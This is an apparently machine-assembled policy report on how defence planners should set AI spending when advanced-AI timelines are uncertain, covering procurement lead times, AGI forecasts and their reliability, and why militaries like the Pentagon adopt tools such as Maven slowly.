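# How Defence Planners Should Set AI Investment When the Arrival of Advanced AI Is Uncertain

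## The budget decision and why timing matters

Defence ministries buy artificial intelligence (AI) much as they buy everything else. Officials estimate a need and ask the legislature for money, and some years later the armed forces receive something they can use. The purchases include chatbots for office work, software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, the computers that run it, and pilotless aircraft. How much a ministry should spend on AI, and when, depends partly on how good AI will be by the time the money takes effect, which nobody knows.

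AI development moves much faster than defence procurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, reports that four leading companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, each model briefly topping the rankings before the next overtook it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, puts the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver a capability at more than twelve years in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

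### From request to money

The US Department of Defense allocates its money through a yearly cycle called planning, programming, budgeting and execution. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. In planning, policy officials and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn national strategy into written guidance on what to invest in and what to give up.
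2. In programming, each military department and agency writes a five-year spending proposal. A central office reviews the proposals and updates the Future Years Defense Program, the department's five-year plan.
3. In budgeting, the comptroller's staff turn the first of those five years into a detailed request, which usually goes to the White House budget office in December and to Congress in February.
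4. In execution, after Congress has voted the money, officials spend it and compare the results with the aims.

The budget cycle for a given year typically begins more than two years before the department expects to spend the money. Fiscal 2029 opens in October 2028, so its planning would typically have begun before October 2026. If the money starts a major weapon programme that takes GAO's average time to deliver, the weapon will arrive after 2040, based on assumptions made in 2026. The later years of the five-year plan are easier to change, because each annual round adjusts them and only the first year becomes a budget request.

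Congress can add a further delay. In early March 2024, five months into the fiscal year, it had still not passed full-year appropriations. Roll Call's *Pentagon's priority on AI spending could shield it from cuts* (2024) describes how this held up the AI money in that year's request. That same month, a commission Congress had set up recommended replacing the whole budget cycle with a simpler one, partly to make spending more flexible during the year.

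Britain plans in longer blocks. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, allots £298 billion over the four financial years to 2029/30. For 2030 to 2035, the ministry has left some spending unallocated so that it can respond to new threats and technology. It also intends to raise its central contingency from 1.2 per cent of the budget to at least 5 per cent by 2035. Airforce Technology, a trade publication, was more critical, pointing out that the government had earlier spoken of funding clarity for a decade. Unallocated money lets the ministry decide later, but suppliers can't hire staff on the strength of it. The ministry has also already earmarked much of the money for those later years, including at least £17 billion for digital networks and targeting.

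### How long different purchases take

Lead time is the time from a decision to spend until the money yields a usable capability. It varies enormously with the thing bought.

Software is quickest. In December 2024 the Pentagon opened an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with $100 million, and according to *Army Leaders Embrace AI for Command Decisions* (2025) the cell ran its four pilot programmes as 90-day experiments. Britain's Taskforce RAID, a unit for getting AI to front-line forces quickly, plans to work in sprints of six to nine months. But these are times to a working trial, and they assume the money is already available. A ministry that has not budgeted for a tool must either wait for the next cycle or take the money from its budget for running costs. In the US, that budget is the operations and maintenance accounts, and Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*,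 warns that a squeeze on them could stall American AI adoption. Officials at five US departments and agencies, including Defense, told GAO that traditional acquisition timeframes were one of their main difficulties in buying AI.

A data centre takes longer. Construction takes about two years, as a rough commercial rule of thumb, and waiting for a grid connection can add more. A classified site also needs security approval before it can hold secret data.

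Even the first steps towards a trained AI workforce are slow. In August 2024 the Pentagon told GAO that it would finish coding its AI work roles (labelling the jobs so that managers can identify who does them) by September 2026, two years later. Recruitment and training would still have to follow.

Aircraft usually count as major programmes, which take twelve years on average. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, meant to take five years. But GAO found that of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 entered with immature technology, which tends to slow programmes down. Britain is putting £300 million into an autonomous fighter jet and wants a demonstrator flying by 2030, though an operational squadron would take longer.

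Submarines are among the slowest defence purchases. Builders cut the first steel for the new American missile submarine in May 2019, with delivery due in 2027 (Dahlgren, 2019, *US Begins Construction on Columbia-class Submarine*). The Navy now expects delivery in 2028 (Breaking Defense, 2026), and a Navy official has promised a first patrol in 2030 (Defense Daily, *Sub Official Vows First Columbia Boat On Patrol By 2030*). That would be eleven years after the first steel was cut, not counting the earlier years of design.

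### What "advanced AI" means, and when it arrives

AI may change radically over a lead time of ten years. One term planners use for what it might become is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition, but there are many others. Some forecasters require a system to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Others look for AI that can automate nearly all AI research, or for an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition matters a great deal. In one survey of AI researchers, the median answer moved by 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of machines that outperform humans at every task.

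Advanced AI is a broader term than AGI and more useful to a defence planner. It covers any AI well beyond what armed forces now use, up to and including AGI. Because the definition is based on military use, a model that a company already runs on its own premises can still count as advanced AI for an army.

This is one reason why "when will it arrive?" has no single answer. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that people often run together:

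- the date when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it;
- the date when organisations have built the capability into widely used products or daily work;
- the date when it begins to have measurable effects at scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or the balance of power.

A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

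The gaps between these dates are hard to predict. American factories had electricity for two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. Armed forces have so far been closer to the factories' slow pace. Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guesses that the US military is five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and maybe closer to ten.

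The date a planner should count back from depends on the purchase. Defences against AI-assisted cyberattack have to be ready soon after the capability exists, because an attacker may be able to use it without a procurement cycle. A logistics system can wait until there is a dependable product to buy. Decisions about the size and shape of a fleet depend on when AI changes how wars go, and an adversary's progress affects that date as much as one's own. In exercises that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

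### What counts as AI spending

Estimates of how much armed forces spend on AI today depend on what counts as AI spending. The American budget request for fiscal 2026 was the first to include a dedicated line for AI and autonomy. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) puts that line at $13.4 billion out of $1.01 trillion. Most of it is for hardware. Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy* (2025) lists undersea drones, drone swarms and pilotless "wingmen" for fighter aircraft alongside basic AI research. Aerial drones alone account for $9.4 billion. Almeida (2026), in *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record*, an article on a software vendor's website, gives $1.2 billion for software and systems integration and only $200 million specifically for AI and automation.

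The British plan has the same ambiguity. It names four AI projects totalling £300 million over four years and separately promises more than £5 billion for uncrewed systems. The ministry expects its total AI investment to be much larger than its spending on specific AI programmes, because other equipment also includes AI.

| What the count includes | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| US fiscal 2026 request: the whole AI and autonomy line | $13.4bn | 1.3% |
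| US: software, integration and dedicated AI only | $1.4bn | 0.14% |
| US: dedicated AI and automation only | $0.2bn | 0.02% |
| UK, four years: named AI projects | £0.3bn | 0.1% |
| UK, four years: named AI projects and uncrewed systems | over £5.3bn | about 1.8% |

So an honest analyst can make the American share more than sixty times larger or smaller by changing what counts as AI. Other methods also have gaps. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description, which leaves out an AI targeting system if its contract description uses neither term. Spending on computing is also hard to classify, because the same servers may run both AI models and payroll.

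The figure most often heard in this debate is that AI accounts for about 1 per cent of the US defence budget. Scharre cited it in an October 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, while arguing that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race, since leaders who call AI their top priority spend far more on the F-35 fighter. The figure came from Bloomberg journalists who had gone through the Pentagon's budget "a couple years ago"; Scharre added that the department had no good internal answer. The written summary by the interviewer, Rodriguez, omits the figure's age and gives it in the present tense.

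A rough number is good enough for that purpose, but it has gaps as a guide to budgeting. Scharre did not say whether Bloomberg's count included drones, and the figure for the 2026 request would depend mostly on whether they were counted. A search through budget documents will also tend to miss classified programmes, AI inside a radar or an aircraft, and software that units pay for out of running costs. The 1 per cent also excludes the private money that built the models. An armed force can rent a very capable system for a tiny fraction of the price of a fighter, so a small share of spending does not prove that the force makes little use of AI.

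### Two rules for setting the budget

Under adoption-led budgeting, planners base AI spending on what current systems have been shown to do and how widely people use them. This approach is attractive because planners can check both. GAO describes a similar practice at leading commercial companies, which regularly revisit a product's business case and invest more as the product shows progress. A planner can follow this rule without being sceptical about AI, since the budget grows quickly if the tools work and spread quickly.

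Under forecast-led budgeting, planners base AI spending on what they expect AI to be able to do when the spending takes effect, rather than on what it can do today, because its capabilities may have changed by then. This doesn't require betting on a particular year for AGI. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as they treat a possible war over Taiwan, as a scenario serious enough to prepare for even if they think it unlikely.

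For a tool that takes 90 days to try out, the two rules give nearly the same answer, because AI will not have changed much by the time the trial ends. Their answers diverge as lead times grow, and the gap is close to its widest for the Columbia submarine. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy, in its fiscal 2026 budget submission, asked for authority to buy five of the boats under one contract covering the years to 2030. The boats' value depends on their being hard to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, that would add up to a century of ordinary progress, before the last of the twelve planned boats had gone on its first deployment.

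An adoption-led planner would ask whether anybody has shown that AI makes a quiet submarine easy to find. If nobody has, the planner would order the five boats and spend the undersea AI money on tools that crews can use now, such as software for sorting sonar recordings. A forecast-led planner would probably still buy submarines, but would also fund research now into AI-driven detection and ways of hiding from it, and might want a contract that lets the Navy stop at three boats.

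The decision depends heavily on how likely the speed-up is, but Pruet and colleagues offer the tenfold figure only as an illustration and decline to predict dates. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in governments taking such prospects seriously. Even with faster science, an adversary would still have to pay for the sensors, build them and lay them across an ocean, all of which would take time. The decision also depends on how long the countermeasures take to develop. If they take two years, the Navy loses very little by waiting for a demonstration, but if they take twelve, it could spend a decade relying on boats that its adversaries can find.

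## What forecasts of advanced AI say and how reliable they are

Unlike OpenAI's paper, many forecasts give dates for advanced AI, with central estimates ranging from about 2030 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differing definitions of advanced AI, but the forecasters' methods also contribute.

### How each method produces a date

The simplest way to forecast advanced AI is to ask the people who build it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. Between the two surveys, the median year by which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, moved from 2060 to 2047. For full automation of labour, it moved from 2164 to 2116. A journal published the 2023 results only in October 2025, so they are older than their publication date suggests.

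The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the gap as an example of how wording affects answers. Wording probably explains a good part of it, since machines that beat humans at every task could presumably do every job. If so, the respondents had no firm date in mind, and neither year deserves much weight on its own.

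The Forecasting Research Institute tries to get better forecasts by asking the same people repeatedly and defining its terms closely. Its panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Tetlock and Karger, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also questions about 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026 it asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

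Both medians assume that the panel will come to agree on this before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80 per cent likely. On that assumption, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 to remove the assumption gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the experts' forecasts reach even odds of AGI in the late 2050s.

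The question is also about what panellists will agree on rather than what AI will be able to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction in 2025 for a similar confusion, because it had presented forecasts of how many panellists would pick a scenario as the probability of that scenario.

Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone and combine them. On Metaculus, one of the largest, the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The platform scores people on their accuracy, and its combined forecasts have a good record on short-term questions. But its questions need checkable criteria, and its criteria for AGI are easier to meet than many definitions, which makes the median date earlier. Forecasters may also wait decades to be scored on their AGI predictions.

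Other forecasters start from computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain, then projected when developers could afford that much. Her central estimate was about 2050. Analysts who later put newer trends into models of this kind got dates around 2030.

The dates these models give depend heavily on how much computing they assume training needs and how fast the available computing grows. If training needs R units of computing, developers can afford A units today, and A grows by a factor of g each year, the date is log(R/A) / log(g) years away. Estimates of R based on the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and a tenfold error in R moves the date by log(10) / log(g) years. The computing used to train leading AI models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that pace a tenfold error moves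 the date by about 17 months. If growth slowed to 30 per cent a year, the same error would move it by almost nine years.

Tom Davidson extended this approach in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research. In his model, AI may go from slightly accelerating research to being able to replace the researchers in only a few years. This result depends heavily on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is very uncertain.

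### Extending a measured trend

The last method extrapolates from measurements of AI systems rather than from guesses about brains. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that, for most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the rate is 50 or 80 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks by how long they take people, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

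The 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, and the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, would take another 3.8 doublings. AI would get there in June 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower rate.

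The measurements are least reliable for long tasks, where forecasters most need them. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or more. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. By October 2026, the newest leading models had no comparable figure.

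Predicting AGI from progress on month-long tasks requires a further judgement. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a new hire could do them without knowing anything about the project. Most jobs are messier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts two forecasters on this point. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median forecast of around 2031 for AGI, while Ege Erdil has argued that it is several decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how much test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

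Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. The project's model uses the stricter kind of definition, which requires AI to match the best human experts.

| Who, and when | What has to happen | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (2060 a year earlier) |
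| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 (2164 a year earlier) |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | The platform's own, easier criteria for AGI | about 2033 (about 2070 in 2020) |
| Cotra's model, 2020 | AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | about 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, late 2025 | AGI | about 2030 (previously about 2027) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
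| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

### Which signals are robust

Sarma and colleagues rate growth in the computing used for training, capital investment, and the direction in which forecasts have moved as highly robust signals. They give a medium rating to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the computing and data used to train it. They give a low rating to specific arrival years and to forecasts of economic effects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, similarly found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

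The RAND ratings measure how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. Even the signals' independence is doubtful. Companies spend much of their capital on computing, so the first two signals overlap. The companies that invest most tend to forecast the earliest dates, and some may be spending because they fear a rival will develop AGI first. Forecasters also read one another's work. A planner who counted the three strong signals as three separate confirmations would be too confident.

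The case against trusting specific years is stronger. AGI hasn't arrived, so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 older predictions about AI and couldn't distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. They also noticed, from limited data, that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter what year they were asked. The 2023 survey's median and the institute's 2026 expert median were both 24 years away. That both fall within this range may be a coincidence, but it is a reason for caution.

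Many forecasters also have an interest in the answer. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. A company raising money has reason to want people to believe that. The evidence can also be compromised. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced a model's performance on them. RAND's own review is also connected to the industry, because models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft. The researchers checked the draft and saw no sign that the models' errors leaned in one direction.

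Forecasts also influence what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. The semiconductor industry then built its plans around it, and companies worked to keep up because they expected their competitors to. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI closer, while a forecast that it is far off can discourage investment. For defence ministries, there is also the risk that an adversary will read a published forecast and start a programme of its own.

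### A forecast that events have overtaken

One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions can now be checked, at least in substance. In August and September 2025 the institute asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Only one had been solved in 25 years, and the experts were asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median answers of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter of them saying 81 per cent or more and a quarter saying 30 per cent or less.

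The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Many of the doubters thought such problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that current AI could not make. One doubter quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them.

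AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics within a year of the survey. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by finding a case in which the equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*).

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it in a statement on his website, quoted in Yates's *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). He had worked with the company's model Claude, which he credited with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. MoveTheNeedle.news'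 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. They said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

The forecasting question is still formally open, though. It resolves only when the Clay institute recognises a solution, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without the AI. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules*, at least two years must pass after publication in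 an approved outlet, and mathematicians must generally accept the result, so neither proof can qualify before late 2028. OpenAI has also said that it won't claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, which may further complicate the question's resolution.

The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, had read the prize rules and gave only 2 per cent for 2027, but 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. The median expert's 10 per cent for 2027 now looks too high for the question as written, because the two-year rule made a positive answer almost impossible. It also looks much too low as an estimate of the chance that AI would be able to do the mathematics by then. Readers who saw only the number could not have known which of the two it measured.

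The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows how much wording can matter. It requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so Alpöge's collaboration with Claude would not count. In mid-2026 the median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

How much should this change a planner's view of the other forecasts? An event in 2026 doesn't refute anyone who gave it a 60 per cent chance by 2040, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. But other forecasts of technical progress have also been too slow:

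- When the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 per cent time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute).
- *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model completes without writing out its reasoning. Its researchers had extended the trend up to April 2026 and expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026 they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes.
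- In an earlier tournament, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to AI advances that later happened, and experts 24.6 per cent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. That comparison leaves out any advances that they expected and that never came.

Hassabis, who had an obvious commercial interest, came closer than the median expert. A rival company solved the problem about two months after his deadline. Planners should therefore give less weight to forecasters with a commercial interest, but not ignore them. They also shouldn't bring every date forward by a fixed amount, because Kokotajlo, who had one of the earliest dates, has had to move it back, and good predictions about tests don't guarantee good predictions about AGI. The institute collected its AGI dates in April and May 2026, before either proof, so its next survey may well give earlier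 dates.

### What a planner can use

A forecast is most useful for a budget when it defines a capability and gives probabilities for a range of years, which "AGI in 2050" does not do. The institute's figures, adjusted as above, give roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, and a 60 per cent chance by 2065, that its panel will agree that a commercial system outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the cost. A planner can use that range to calculate when to start spending, and can revise the range when new evidence arrives.

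The capability being forecast also has to match the purchase. The institute's definition suits a ministry planning its headquarters staff or intelligence analysis, because it requires the AI to be on sale at or below a set price. It excludes physical work, so it is a poor guide to buying drones or ships. METR's time horizon is more relevant to cyber defence, because its tasks include cybersecurity and AI-enabled cyber threats may emerge well before AGI.

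The military effect can come before the civilian milestone if an attacker needs only part of the capability. It can also come long after, because an armed force has to test a system, clear it for classified networks and train people to use it. If Scharre's guess of a five-to-ten-year lag is right, a commercial system that arrives in 2039 would become a military capability between 2044 and 2049.

None of these forecasts helps much with the submarines, because none deals with finding boats under water. The Navy would have to commission its own forecasts. It could ask forecasters for the chance that an AI-assisted sensor network will track a quiet submarine for a week in an ocean trial by 2035. The Millennium Prize question suggests using a demonstration as the test, since official acceptance may come years later. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, which show how a forecast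 would change under different decisions. The Navy could ask for one estimate that assumes an adversary keeps its sensor budget the same and another that assumes the adversary doubles it.

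## Why armed forces are slow to adopt AI

Scharre guesses that the adoption lag, the time between a capability becoming available and an armed force using it effectively, is five to ten years. The lag consists of many smaller delays with different causes. A ministry can shorten contract negotiations by changing a rule, but it can't make headquarters staff learn to plan differently that way.

The best-documented example is Maven Smart System, American software from the data company Palantir. It puts intelligence from many sources on a single map and helps officers choose targets and the weapons to strike them. The Pentagon started the project behind it in 2017. In 2026 Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

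### From a demonstration to a unit

An AI tool usually starts with a requirement, a statement of what the armed forces need it to do. Maven's was simple because, according to Lawfare, Drew Cukor, a Marine officer at the Pentagon, just wanted AI to go through drone footage. A colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017.

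Most tools have no such patron, and formal requirements suit AI badly because people learn what they want from it by using it. Maven began by identifying objects in video. Officials now want it to cover logistics, budgets and a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, a need that became clear only during the Iran war. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps handled this problem by developing Maven through a series of exercises, with software companies revising it as soldiers used it.

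Funding then has to come through a budget cycle that typically begins more than two years ahead. Maven went almost nine years without becoming a programme of record, an approved programme with its own place in the budget. In a memo on 9 March 2026, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered officials to give it that status by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including a change in who grants Maven's security approval. Nearly two months after the deadline, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) still described the change in status as something the leadership had ordered, and didn't say whether it had happened. The Pentagon wouldn't confirm who was running Maven, and an anonymous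 source said its director, an Army colonel, no longer held the post.

Contracting used to be among the worst obstacles. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies, who found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon's AI office, said in September 2026 that flexible agreements and an online marketplace had cut the time to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that a company can satisfy the competition rules with a five-minute video. Choosing a vendor is only part of the process, though. The U.S. Marine Corps presented getting a contract for Maven within five months of its units' request as an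 achievement, even though Maven already existed.

Security approval slows adoption. Before software can run on a military network, a responsible official must grant it an "authority to operate". Stanley described these approvals as a bottleneck that is very hard to get around, and said the path from a public announcement to authority to operate "could be 18 months".

ChatGPT's launch on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI tools, gives a more exact measure of the delay. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026)). In June an official expected the launch in early July, but it came on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement, and only for unclassified work. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), engineers preparing such a launch build a version separate from the commercial one, find computing power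 for it and keep track of each user's security permissions. The National Security Agency then looks for ways that an attacker could get in or the model could get out. If time horizons keep doubling about every 129 days, the tasks that leading models can handle become about three times longer during a 203-day wait.

Even approved software is of little use without data. Cukor said that before Maven, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, many with their own formats. Network owners can also refuse access. *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that in April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT, a chatbot from the Air Force's research laboratory, from its networks. Secrecy rules add to the problem, and a Pentagon memo on them referred to "dysfunction".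 *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an attempt to have AI do some of the classification work.

Integration means connecting the tool to the systems people already use, and it has to happen again whenever a component changes. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on classified networks and supplied Maven's language abilities. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said he couldn't easily switch on other models because integrating each one into classified systems takes a lot of work. Palantir has said its software works with many models, so the networks probably caused much of the difficulty.

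Training often starts after a tool has reached units. In 2026, Army instructors were still developing an eight-hour course for Maven operators, and the training plan's lead said the Army was fielding the system "so fast" that instructors had to deliver training as quickly as possible (U.S. Army, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). The Pentagon has also set up a task force that places technical experts in units to help them use GenAI.mil (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

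Doctrine, an armed force's agreed way of fighting, is the last thing to change. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre argued that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. Britain sent tanks into battle in 1916, but the German army showed in 1940 how much armoured divisions could do. Commanders who used to wait hours for satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked. Stanley said that this requires them to rethink how they make decisions, but nobody has measured how long that takes.

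| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a vendor | Pentagon marketplace and flexible agreements, 2026 | under 10 days, down from months |
| Request to contract | Marine Corps and Maven | under 5 months |
| Announcement to launch on an unclassified network | ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | 203 days |
| Public announcement to authority to operate | Stanley's estimate | up to 18 months |
| Approval of the project to the order for a programme of record | Maven | almost 9 years |

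Some of these periods overlap, and Maven's nine years include developing the technology. But a budget request made two years ahead, followed by 18 months of contracting and approval, takes about three and a half years. If Scharre's guess is right, the rest of the lag comes from steps that nobody routinely times, such as making data accessible, connecting old systems, training and doctrine.

### Testing on a slower schedule

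Congress put a timetable for testing AI into law in December 2025. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, requires a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must cover performance, testing procedures, security and compliance with ethical principles. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, lists deadlines of 1 June 2026 for creating the team, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for assessing major systems.

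AI moves much faster than the law's timetable. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 and had more than a million users before the deadline for setting up the team. The portal will have been running for just over two years by the deadline for assessing it. If time horizons kept growing at that pace, they would increase about seventeenfold between the law's passage and the framework, and more than fiftyfold by the time the assessments were due.

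Units are using AI despite the late deadlines. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave officials 120 days to update procurement so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. That deadline is eight months before the framework's, so the Pentagon can adopt systems widely before it has a common way of finding out where they fail.

A framework that takes 18 months to write could still be useful, because a good testing procedure can be run again when a new model makes the old results out of date. A bigger weakness may be the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year. It would include an office chatbot for 500 clerks but exclude a targeting aid for 40 operators. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point, that some of the most powerful systems might have very few users.

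### What theories of diffusion predict

The best-known theory of how military innovations spread is adoption-capacity theory, which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost very little, but older militant groups with settled ways of fighting tended not to adopt it. Horowitz expects organisations to adapt more easily if they are young, experiment a lot and define their main task broadly.

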